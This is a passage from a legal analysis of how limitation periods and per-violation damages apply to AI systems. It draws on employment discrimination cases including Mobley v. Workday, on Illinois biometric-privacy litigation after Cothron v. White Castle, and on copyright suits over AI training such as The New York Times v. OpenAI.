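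Because each draw gave rise to its own claim, the class lost its claim over the first one, in May 1996. That draw took place about ten and a half months before the charge, so it fell outside the filing period by less than three weeks. When the case returned to the Seventh Circuit, the court ordered the remedy changed to exclude the May 1996 hires but upheld the ruling on the later draws, according to Midpage's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2011). The judges thought hiring from a ranked list, highest scores first, might have served a business necessity, according to Justia's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2011). The city instead drew random batches from everyone above 89, repeatedly using a tool with a discriminatory effect.

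### From a pass mark to a trained model

*Lewis* was difficult because Chicago chose its cut-off once and then applied it many times without reconsidering it, as happens with an AI model. Adopting the cut-off corresponds to training a model or deciding to put it into service, and each draw corresponds to inference. If a law forbids using a system with a certain effect, *Lewis* supports treating each run as a new violation, even when nobody has touched the system since its launch. *Lewis* also answers the developer's argument from the Toyota case, because the Supreme Court required a new use, not a new decision.

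AI screening is in one respect an easier case than the firefighters' exam in *Lewis*. Chicago graded each candidate once, so the city could say that it had done its harm by January 1996. A screening model that a developer trained in 2022 first affects a 2026 job applicant when it scores that person in 2026. The harder question from *Lewis* returns when a company stores an old score and keeps using it. A recruiter's tool that searches last year's applicants for new vacancies, and passes over the same low-scoring person each month, works much like Chicago's list.

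However, the holding depends on a statute that forbids use of the practice and, unlike negligence, applies no matter how careful the employer was. If a developer skips a safety test in 2024 and its model's advice injures a user in 2026, the user could call the 2026 answer a new careless act, but would have to show that a careful company would have fixed or withdrawn the model by then. If nothing after release would have alerted the company, the only careless act is the missed test, and the answer is its result. *Lewis* doesn't help the user show a new careless act, because the Court never considered what Chicago should have known in October 1996. Whether the answer counts as a new act matters little for the limitation period but could decide the case under a statute of repose.

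Chicago also adopted the cut-off and made the draws itself. With AI, one company may train the model, another may build it into hiring software, and an employer may switch it on. A rule that treats each use as a violation must still specify which of them is the user.

### Mobley v. Workday

That question is central to the leading US case on AI screening of job applicants. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort applications. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, filed an EEOC charge in June 2021 and sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards, was qualified for them, and got none. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

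Workday's main defence was that it only supplies software and is not an employer. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence at this early stage. Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates. The supplier of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter people by age would not be an agent, because the employer makes the choice, whereas Workday's tools allegedly took part in the decision. The judge dismissed the intentional discrimination claims for lack of facts showing intent, but let the disparate impact claims proceed. The case therefore falls under *Lewis* rather than *Ledbetter*, unless evidence of intent emerges.

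The judge defined the challenged practice as Workday's use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. Mobley alleges that the tools are biased because they learned from biased data, including data about employers' existing staff. He does not claim that training them was itself unlawful.

The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the individual act more precisely. In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged forty and over so that they could join his age discrimination claim. The group covers those whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them for hire, if the result went to the employer or was an automatic rejection. All of those events happen at inference. The injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so at this stage applicants need not show that they would have got the job.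 Yet the judge found that the AI system was a single policy common to them all, so claims over thousands of separate screenings can go forward together. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue.

No reported ruling in the case decides when an applicant's time to complain begins. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a case history that runs to December 2025, mentions none, and the reported 2026 orders deal with other disputes. The group certified in 2025 covers people who applied on or after September 24, 2020. That date is eight or nine months before Mobley's charge, and so within 300 days of it, but the judge did not explain the date or decide a deadline.

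Under existing doctrine, each rejection would probably start its own deadline, because *Morgan* lists a refusal to hire among the discrete acts. Mobley's rejections before August 2020 would then be too old for his June 2021 charge, and he could not make them timely by calling the whole series a continuing violation. Counting from the training or launch of the software would be even harsher, because someone who first applied in 2024 might have lost the right to complain before applying. The reading of Title VII in *Lewis* avoids that result.

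The three federal statutes in the case do not support that conclusion equally well. Mobley's race claim falls under Title VII, and the Court decided *Lewis* on the word "uses" in that statute. The disability statute also forbids "using" tests that screen out disabled people. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has no matching sentence. It forbids employers to limit, segregate or classify people in ways that harm them because of age. A court could easily read that as covering each classification by a model, but doing so would extend *Lewis*. So far, applicants have won permission to proceed together only on the age claim.

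Workday has disputed whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. Judge Lin ruled in March 2026 that they can, and by July she had refused to allow an immediate appeal, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. The applicants' own suits matter more because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley.

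In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that she relied on allegations that Workday designed, developed and controlled its tools from its California headquarters and carried out the screening there. She held that the company is responsible under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Where the tools were developed mattered in deciding which state's law applies, but each applicant's complaint is still about being screened out.

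If each use of an AI tool counts as a separate wrong, applicants must show that the tool was used on them, and Workday is now relying on how hard that is to prove. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026 the company asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the filings, reports that nearly 500 of the employers named in the applicants' declarations had not enabled any of the disputed features, while 112 had. Workday also says that the features came from two different companies, were trained on different data and work as each customer configures them, which would undermine the claim that there was a single policy. These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear them on March 9,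 2027. But an applicant who receives only a rejection email cannot tell whether a model or a recruiter assessed the application, and Workday and its customers hold the records that would show which.

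## Counting every use: what fingerprint-scan litigation shows

A worker who must scan her fingerprint to open her computer knows that the machine processed her, and roughly how often, whereas an applicant whom Workday's software may have rejected has to prove that a model scored her at all. Illinois lets such workers sue for a fixed sum per violation if their employer never obtained their consent. Its courts have therefore had to consider the cost of liability for each use of a machine in far more detail than any AI case has so far required.

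### The duty to get consent

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Legislators worried that a person can replace a compromised social security number but not a compromised fingerprint. Section 15(b) forbids a private company to collect this data until it has told the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and has received a written release. Section 15(d) requires consent before the company discloses the data to anyone else, with a few exceptions such as a warrant. An employer may make the release a condition of the job, so a form that staff sign on their first day can satisfy both duties.

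Section 20 allows anyone "aggrieved by a violation" to sue. The winner may recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater, plus lawyers' fees. These fixed sums, called *statutory damages*, let victims recover money without proving what the loss of privacy cost them. In a 2019 case against the theme park company Six Flags, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation is itself the injury, so a worker can sue without showing that anyone misused her fingerprint.

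The violation and the injury happen at the same moment, so the date and number of violations determine whether a worker sues in time and how much she can claim.

### Cothron v. White Castle

Latrina Cothron has worked for the hamburger chain White Castle since 2004 and manages one of its Illinois restaurants. Shortly after she started, the company began requiring employees to scan a fingerprint to open their computers and pay stubs. An outside vendor checked each scan and authorised access. The Act took effect in October 2008, but by her account White Castle did not ask for her consent until 2018. She sued that December, under a five-year limitation period.

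White Castle argued that any claim had accrued in 2008, with Cothron's first scan after the Act took effect. If so, her time to sue had run out in 2013. Cothron argued that each scan gave her a new claim, so she could still sue over scans from the most recent five years. A federal appeals court found both readings reasonable and referred the question to the state's highest court.

In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a separate claim accrues each time a company scans a person's biometric data, or transmits it to a third party, without consent. The majority relied mainly on the verbs in the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. White Castle argued that to "collect", "capture" or "obtain" a fingerprint means to gain control of it, which can happen only once. The majority replied that the system had to capture the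 fingerprint again each time to compare it with the stored print. White Castle also argued that the Act refers to a single moment when it says a company may not collect data "unless it first" gets consent. The majority read those words as fixing when consent must come, not as limiting the rule to the first collection.

The majority also found White Castle's position inconsistent. The company had held Cothron's print for years before the Act existed, so her first scan after October 2008 was already a routine check against a stored copy. If routine checks were not collections, that scan could not have started the limitation period either.

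Justice Overstreet, writing for the three dissenters, argued that White Castle obtained a worker's fingerprint once and afterwards only compared new scans with the copy it already had. He compared this to a middle name, which you can tell someone many times but disclose to them only once. In his view, a worker loses control of her fingerprint at the first scan and loses nothing more at later ones. He relied on the rule from *Feltmeier* that when a single act causes all the later damage, the limitations period runs from that act.

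The majority focused on the scanner, which does the same thing at every scan, while the dissenters focused on the worker's loss, which they thought happened only once. The dissent is persuasive about fingerprints because the company learns nothing new from a second scan of the same finger. It is weaker on the wording of the Act, which forbids capturing the data, because a scanner captures it every time.

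Justice Overstreet also objected that a worker who loses nothing by waiting has a reason to delay her suit while the damages grow. An employer that used her fingerprint to unlock her computer could owe hundreds or thousands of times the $5,000 owed by a company that knowingly sold the print to a stranger. The majority answered with a concern the federal appeals court had raised, that if only the first scan counted, an employer that had already broken the law would have little reason to start complying. The dissenters thought that a court order and the damages owed to each new employee would be reason enough.

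### What each count would cost

White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 current and former workers could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per worker. At $1,000 per violation, that is roughly 1,790 violations each. Justice Overstreet assumed that Cothron opened her computer five days a week and her pay stub once a week, for fifty weeks a year, which makes 300 scans a year. Under the majority's rule, if every scan also counts as a disclosure to the vendor, Cothron would reach 1,790 violations in about three years.

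One recovery per worker would total $9.5 million at the lower rate and $47.5 million at the higher one. If each worker could recover once for collection and once for disclosure, the range would be $19 million to $95 million. The company argued that sums of this size were enough to make businesses comply.

The majority accepted that its reading might have harsh consequences, but held that it had to apply the statute's clear wording. It reasoned that damages appeared to be discretionary, because section 20 provides that a winning plaintiff "may" recover the fixed sums. A trial judge could therefore choose an award that compensated the workers and deterred future violations without destroying the business. The majority also invited the legislature to clarify how courts should assess damages.

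In July 2023 the court refused White Castle's request to reconsider, again over three dissents. The Washington Legal Foundation's *A WLF-Digested Dissenting Opinion* (2023) reprints Justice Overstreet's objections. He wrote that the court had given trial judges no standard for deciding which companies would pay nothing and which would face ruin. He also showed how the rule could punish a fairly careful employer. If a business with 100 employees gets consent forms from 95, and the other five use a fingerprint time clock four times a day for one working week before they sign, those 100 scans could lead to $100,000 in damages.

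A case against the railway BNSF showed how much damages could depend on how violations were counted. In October 2022, before *Cothron*, a federal jury found that the company had violated the Act 45,600 times, once for each truck driver in the class. At $5,000 each, the judgment came to $228 million. The drivers' lawyer asked the judge to count 136,800 violations, which would have tripled the judgment to $684 million. The judge later set the award aside and the parties settled. New cases under the Act reportedly rose by 65 percent in the two months after *Cothron*. Business groups told the court that nobody in more than 1,700 cases since 2019 had alleged a data breach or identity theft.

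When Cothron's case returned to federal court, the Seventh Circuit held in *Latrina Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023) that she had sued in time over some of the scans. It declined to consider how much White Castle might owe because the appeal concerned only the deadline for suing.

### The 2024 amendment

The legislature acted on the invitation within eighteen months. Plural's *SB 2979* (2024), an entry on a legislation-tracking site, records that the bill passed the state House on May 16, 2024. It became law on August 2. The amendment lets employees sign their releases electronically and adds two paragraphs to section 20. Under one, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method "has committed a single violation", for which that person can get at most one recovery. The other applies the same limit to repeated disclosures to the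 same recipient.

The wording leaves room for more than one recovery per worker. An employer probably exposes itself to another if it adds a face scanner to its fingerprint clock or starts sending the prints to a second vendor. The limits apply only to collection and disclosure, not to the Act's separate ban on selling biometric data.

The legislature did not say whether the amendment covered suits already under way. The Seventh Circuit decided that question in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* on April 1, 2026. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times as he entered and left its facilities. At $5,000 a scan, his claim alone was worth $7.5 million. The court decided his case together with two others about time clocks, one of which was a proposed class action with potential damages in the billions of dollars.

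In Illinois, a change to people's rights and duties normally applies only to later events, but a change in procedure, which the state's courts take to include a change to remedies, also applies to pending cases. The three judges unanimously held that the amendment changed only the remedy, so it applied to all three cases. They noted that the legislature had put the new wording in the section on damages and left section 15, which contains the duties, untouched. They also reasoned that a cap on damages took away no right, because the majority in *Cothron* had remarked that damages were discretionary, so workers had never been sure of receiving a particular sum.

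The ruling can also affect which court hears a case, because courts may have to reassess whether they have federal jurisdiction, as the law firm Jackson Lewis notes in *BIPA Cases* (2026). Many of these suits are in federal court because the parties come from different states, and an individual suit brought on that basis must involve more than $75,000. A driver limited to a single $5,000 recovery falls short of that amount, which 1,500 separate claims would easily exceed.

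*Clay* is a federal court's prediction of how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and the state court could still disagree. Defence lawyers have nevertheless welcomed it. In *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that advises defendants, says it expects the ruling to restrain settlement demands. The firm believes plaintiffs' lawyers had been using the threat of ruinous damages to inflate those demands.

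### One payment, many clocks

The amendment's phrase "a single violation" suggests that it also changed when a claim accrues, but this is less clear. If 1,500 scans are now one violation, a company could argue that the violation happened at the first scan and that the limitation period started then. White Castle made that argument before the amendment and lost.

The workers in *Clay* also read the phrase as changing the violation itself, but with the opposite aim of keeping the amendment from applying to their pending cases. They argued that the amendment had turned thousands of violations into one and so must have changed their rights. A federal trial judge had taken that view in an earlier case, reasoning that whether someone has been injured once or more than a thousand times is a matter of substance.

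The Seventh Circuit rejected this reading. It noted that the word "violation" appears in section 20, not section 15, and that *Cothron* had interpreted only section 15. In its view, *Cothron* decided when claims accrue, and the amendment set how much a person can recover without altering when a claim arises. Law360's *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026) likewise describes the decision as limiting what a worker can recover after a violation without changing what the Act forbids.

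The distinction is less clean than that account suggests, because the majority in *Cothron* wrote that "violations occur with every scan or transmission". Still, the court's reading in *Clay* fits the amendment better. A legislature that wanted time to run from the first scan could easily have said so, but it limited recoveries instead. *Clay* does not settle when the limitation period starts, though, because nobody in the case was arguing about a missed deadline. What the court wrote about accrual was part of its reasoning on pending cases.

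Suppose an employer scans a worker's fingerprint every working day from January 2019 without her consent, and she sues in December 2026. If the amendment changed only how much she can recover, each scan still has its own five-year limitation period. Her claims for scans since December 2021 are in time, and she can receive $1,000 or $5,000. If the amendment made all the scans one violation dated from the first, her time to sue ran out in January 2024 and she receives nothing.

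On the first reading, a law can start a new limitations period with each use of a machine and still allow only one payment per person. This addresses Justice Overstreet's complaint about delay, because a worker gains nothing by waiting for more scans. It also makes the choice between separate accrual and a continuing tort matter much less, since a single scan within the last five years is enough for the full payment under either rule.

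The disadvantage is that the employer's thousandth unlawful scan of the same worker adds almost nothing to what it owes her, though it does extend the time in which she can sue. A company that has already paid her might even claim that it owes nothing for further scans, although a court could still order it to stop.

### From scans to answers

The same arithmetic works for an AI service. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot ten questions a day for a year, and a statute sets damages at the Illinois rates for each unlawful answer. The chatbot gives 3.65 billion answers that year. The table compares a service whose answers are all unlawful with one where one answer in 10,000 is unlawful and the unlawful answers are spread randomly among users.

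| Unlawful answers | Paid per answer | Paid once per person |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | $3.65 trillion to $18.25 trillion | $1 billion to $5 billion |
| One in 10,000 | $365 million to $1.8 billion | $306 million to $1.5 billion |

The cap of one payment per person cuts the bill by more than 99.9 percent for the first service but by only about 16 percent for the second. The second service's 365,000 unlawful answers reach about 306,000 different people, most of whom receive just one. Real failures would probably be less random. If a chatbot gave unlawful answers mostly in long conversations with a few distressed users, the cap would reduce the total much further.

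White Castle was like the first service. It left out one step, getting consent, and every scan repeated the omission until the company corrected it. The number of scans therefore reflected how often people used the machine and how long the company delayed, but not how careless the original omission was. An AI developer whose model occasionally gives a dangerous answer is more like the second service. Each failure is a distinct event, and halving the failure rate would roughly halve the damages. Per-use damages give that developer a more sensible incentive than they gave White Castle, at least while the total stays within what the developer can pay.

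No general American statute sets fixed damages for each bad chatbot answer. In an ordinary negligence or libel suit the victim recovers for harm, so dividing the same harm into more claims does not increase the damages. A total like White Castle's is a risk only where a legislature sets a sum per violation, as the Florida companion-chatbot bill proposed, and does not define what counts as one violation.

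Some existing laws already reach individual uses of AI, and the clearest example is products that join and transcribe online meetings. The Illinois Act covers voiceprints, so a note-taker that recognises speakers by their voices may need written consent from everyone in the meeting, including people who never signed up for it, depending on what the software extracts from the recording. If ten people meet weekly for fifty weeks and the product takes everyone's voiceprint each time, it makes 500 captures. *Cothron* would have allowed up to $500,000 for these at the lower rate, and the amendment reduces that to $10,000.

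People who object to note-takers have also brought claims under wiretap laws, which forbid recording or intercepting a conversation without the required consent. These laws protect what people say, and each meeting contains something new. Justice Overstreet's argument that nothing more is lost after the first scan would therefore be much weaker, and a court could treat every recorded conversation as a separate wrong even under the dissenters' approach. The same is true of newly written chatbot answers.

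Even where each conversation is a separate wrong, the sum owed depends on whether the law counts calls, days or violations. The federal law on unwanted telemarketing calls allows a fixed amount for each call. The federal Wiretap Act allows the greater of a daily amount and a lump sum, so fifty unlawful recordings in one day may cost no more than a single recording. California's wiretap law sets an amount per violation, the same unit that led to the dispute in Illinois.

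A legislature writing a new AI statute could avoid that dispute by setting separate rules for how payments are counted and when the limitation period starts. If a companion chatbot harms a child over many conversations, the statute could provide for one payment of $10,000 and start the limitation period at the last conversation. The family would then have the full period to sue after the harm stopped, and the operator would not owe more for each additional conversation.

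## Training as the act: copyright and data protection claims

An Illinois employer can break the state's biometric law by scanning a finger, whatever happens to the print afterwards. Copyright law works in much the same way. In the United States, a company that copies a work without permission can infringe the owner's exclusive right to copy it, even if no outsider ever reads the copy. Developers copy enormous amounts of text to train language models, so a newspaper can have a claim over training before the developer releases anything, even if the model never repeats a sentence of its reporting. European data protection law also applies to training, because it regulates collecting and storing information about people as well as publishing it.

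### Three possible copies

A developer might copy the same article into its training dataset, the model's weights and the model's output. Each copy would be a separate act with its own date.

Copying works into a dataset is the clearest example of an act that takes place at training. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York summarised the complaints in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* as alleging that OpenAI scraped articles from the web, stored them in datasets and loaded copies into computer memory for training. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that news articles were among the material. The company used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's public index of billions of webpages, some of which contained news.

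It is disputed whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on. Nobody can read an article by opening the weights file, but a model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation. The New York Times alleges that training encoded huge numbers of its works in OpenAI's models.

An output copies an article only if it reproduces the protected wording, because anyone may repeat the facts. Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case, therefore dismissed a complaint by the Center for Investigative Reporting about ChatGPT's short summaries of its articles. Verbatim output seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim passages in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly low rates. The longest passage anyone identified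 in real chats was 43 words long. The Times attached more than 100 pages of examples to its complaint, but OpenAI says the newspaper manipulated its prompts to get them.

These figures show why training matters so much to the publishers. If only outputs infringed, the evidence from real conversations would support claims over a few short passages. If training infringes too, the case covers millions of articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works and that, according to OpenAI, the publishers' experts say 6.3 million of them were used in training.

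Whether a claim targets training or output also affects who is responsible. The publishers had argued that if ChatGPT's users infringed by obtaining copied text, OpenAI had contributed to that infringement. They dropped this claim against OpenAI after the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* narrowed liability for other people's infringement. *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) describes the August order that permanently ended the claim. The publishers must now show that OpenAI itself made the copies, which is easiest for training because no user takes part.

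### The New York Times and the three-year limit

A copyright owner has three years to sue after the claim accrues. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, and the publishers of the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and six other local papers sued on April 30, 2024. Both complaints alleged that OpenAI had built datasets from their articles and trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on them in 2019 and 2020. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss those claims as filed too late.

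In an opinion of April 4, 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss the newspapers' infringement claims as too late. He applied the discovery rule, so OpenAI had to show that the Times knew or should have known of the copying by December 27, 2020, three years before it sued. For the local papers, the date was April 30, 2021.

OpenAI argued that by 2020 it was "common knowledge" that its datasets included the publishers' work. It cited a May 2020 article on Microsoft's website about models that learned language by examining billions of public webpages. It relied even more on the Times's own report of November 24, 2020, about a month before the cut-off, that OpenAI's system had analysed nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet.

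The judge found this insufficient for two main reasons. First, copyright owners have no general duty to search the internet for infringements, so OpenAI had to point to something that would have prompted the publishers to investigate. It gave no reason why they would have known of the Microsoft article. Second, a newspaper reading that a company had analysed a trillion words would not have learned that the company had copied the newspaper's articles. OpenAI also argued that a publisher as sophisticated as the Times should have acted sooner, but the federal appeals court for New York had already refused to hold sophisticated owners to a stricter standard.

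The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that the complaints were true. He noted that evidence might yet show that the publishers knew in time to sue. Still, his reasoning gives some protection to anyone whose work went into an undisclosed dataset. Keeping training data secret makes infringement harder to prove, but it also leaves the developer open to suits for longer. A developer that published a searchable list of its sources could argue much more strongly that the three years had begun, though an owner could reply that it had no duty to search the list. Law360's *Image Search Technology Raises New Copyright Questions* describes a similar question that courts are already weighing about photographs, since software can now find decade-old copies online but still misses some.

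### Where the case stands

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The publishers want him to find that the defendants copied their work at five stages, including acquisition, training and output. OpenAI bases its motion on fair use, an implied licence for pages that ChatGPT fetches while browsing, and defects in a claim about missing copyright notices. OpenAI did not seek judgment on the limitation period, but it could presumably still argue at trial that the publishers knew about the copying early enough to sue within that period.

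Fair use is a defence that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. If Judge Stein accepts the defence for training in the New York Times's case against OpenAI, the date of the training will no longer matter for liability. In June 2025, two California judges found that training on books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The Times says its case differs because the authors who sued in those cases did not show that AI output competed with their work, according to Axios's *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*. The US Department of Justice has filed a brief supporting OpenAI.

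On November 6, Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 outside briefs in the combined litigation (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). In the companion suit by book authors, the parties have since finished their written arguments and are waiting for a hearing date (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026). Any trial would take place in 2027 at the earliest.

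A court can also reach different answers for different acts. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, describes a brief in which the Wikimedia Foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching webpages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup distinguished between acts within the training stage, holding that training on the books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims about how it had acquired the books, not about what its models later wrote.

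### When a new clock starts

Even without a discovery rule, a developer that keeps copying can be sued over recent copies after claims over older ones have expired. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), Paula Petrella had inherited the rights in her father's 1963 screenplay, which she said the 1980 film *Raging Bull* copied. She renewed the copyright in 1991 but did not sue until 2009, and claimed only for infringements in the previous three years. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed her to seek damages despite the delay, because each infringing act starts its own three-year period. This is the separate-accrual rule that Illinois applied to the Toyota allocations. Any claim over copies of the film from the 1990s had expired.

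In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Court held that a copyright owner with a timely claim can recover damages however long ago the infringement took place. Sherman Nealy, a Florida music producer, said that others had licensed his company's songs without permission while he was in prison, and he sued in 2018 over uses going back to 2008. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the discovery rule made his suit timely.

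Before *Nealy*, the federal appeals court for New York let owners sue late under the discovery rule but limited their damages to the three years before the suit. Under that limit, the Times could have sued over the 2020 training of GPT-3 but recovered no damages for it. The discovery rule itself is less secure. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting in *Nealy* with two colleagues, thought the Copyright Act almost certainly did not allow it. If the Supreme Court ever agrees, claims over undisclosed training could expire before owners learn of the training.

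Suppose that in 2020 a developer copies an article into a dataset and trains its first model on that dataset. It trains a second model on the same dataset in March 2024. The copyright owner learns about the dataset in 2025. In October 2026 the second model reproduces a paragraph of the article for a user, and the owner sues in January 2027.

| Infringing act | If time runs from the act | If time runs from discovery |
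|---|---|---|
| Dataset and first training run, 2020 | Expired in 2023 | In time |
| Second training run, March 2024 | In time, with two months to spare | In time |
| Output, October 2026 | In time | In time |

If an output reproduces protected wording, the user receives a new copy, and under *Petrella* the copyright owner has a separate three years to sue over it. A claim over one paragraph reproduced in 2026 does not revive an expired claim over the copying of the whole article in 2020.

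The second training run is a harder case, because a developer could argue that it only went on using a dataset it already had, as Chicago went on using its tunnel. The better reply is that training loads the article into memory and processes it again, so the developer makes another copy, though that copy may be too brief to count. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the federal appeals court for New York held that data a machine kept for no more than 1.2 seconds was too short-lived to be a copy. A judge might therefore have to find out how long each batch of text stayed in memory. Developers also gather new data for new models, and any newly scraped copy of an article would be a new act.

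No court has squarely decided whether each new model starts a new limitations period. In the authors' case, Judge Stein confined the suit to models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o Mini and struck out references to newer ones such as GPT-5, according to Particle News' *Judge lets authors download and output claims proceed against OpenAI*. Authors who want to challenge a newer model would presumably have to bring another suit, and OpenAI could then dispute when the limitations period for that suit began. After years of publicity about AI training, OpenAI's "common knowledge" argument would be much stronger than it was for 2020.

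Ordinary answers do not restart the limitation period for claims over training. A model that gives a recipe in its own words copies no newspaper article, so the developer commits no new copyright infringement unless the weights themselves contain a copy. The result differs from *Lewis* because Title VII covers the use of a practice, while copyright law forbids copying and a few other listed acts. It does not forbid using a product merely because its maker copied something to build it.

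Repeated training does not multiply statutory damages either. An owner who registered the work in time can choose these damages, normally $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner receives one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. Illinois adopted a similar limit after *Cothron*, but it applies per person rather than per work.

The damages still depend heavily on what counts as one work. The publishers have asked Judge Stein to rule that each article is a separate work, rather than each issue of a newspaper. The Times is suing over 6,030,928 articles published from 1928 to 2024. At $750 each, those articles come to about $4.5 billion, while the roughly 35,000 issues a daily paper printed in those years come to about $26 million.

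### Whether the weights contain a copy

Two European courts reached different conclusions on this point in the same month. In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), decided by the High Court in London on November 4, the photo agency Getty Images sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The remaining copyright claim was for *secondary infringement*, which covers dealings with infringing goods after they are made. UK law forbids a business to import, possess or sell an "infringing copy" if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy is infringing. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store Getty's photographs.

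On November 11 the Munich Regional Court ruled the other way in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. It considered them present in the weights, even though they existed there only as probabilities, because a machine could turn them back into text. German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that this exception covers copies made for analysis but not works that remain in the finished model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rather than the users who typed the prompts.

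The German and English rulings conflict less than they appear to, because both fit a rule under which a model contains copies of only the works it can reproduce. The German judges had evidence that the model in their case output particular lyrics almost intact, while the English judge found that the model in the other case did not store the photographs at all. Under this rule, whether a model's weights are a copy would depend on the song or article in question.

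Under such a rule, the news publishers might succeed for only a small part of their archives. OpenAI says the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some on models unavailable to the public, to extract articles. It says they obtained partial text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the works tested, and on average under 4.4 percent of each of those works. A court would have to decide how much of an article a model must be able to reproduce before the weights count as a copy of it.

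OpenAI's lawyer Joe Gratz has argued that learning is not storage. In a hearing reported by Digiday, he said that anyone who hears the start of the Beatles' "Yesterday" can finish the line without having a copy of the song in their brain. The comparison explains why memorising does not seem like theft, but the US Copyright Act weakens it by defining copies as material objects that fix a work so that people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A person's memory is not usually thought of as such an object, whereas a file of weights sits on a disk and a computer can produce text from it. Gratz's argument is strongest for the great majority of articles, which nobody has managed to extract.

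Neither ruling is final. The English judge let Getty appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if it does not contain one. A clause in the UK statute supports this argument by treating an imported article as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, and Getty says making Stable Diffusion there would have done so. The case was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

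OpenAI's appeal in the GEMA case was still pending on July 31, 2026, when the same Munich court ruled against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. The court barred Suno from reproducing certain songs, or using them to train its model, without permission (laut.de, *KI-Urteil*, 2026). The case concerned six hits, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and Suno had admitted using some of them in development. Suno must also pay damages, though the court has not yet set the amount (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). Suno can still appeal.

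If the weights contain a copy, a developer's liability extends beyond the training run. Copying the file to another data centre would be a new reproduction, and offering the weights for download could be a new distribution. Under *Petrella*, each would start its own limitation period. A company that downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines might also infringe, even if it had never handled the training data. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which could then include the model itself. If the weights contain no copy, a copyright owner with no claim over outputs can sue only over the training and the dataset.

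### Where the training happened

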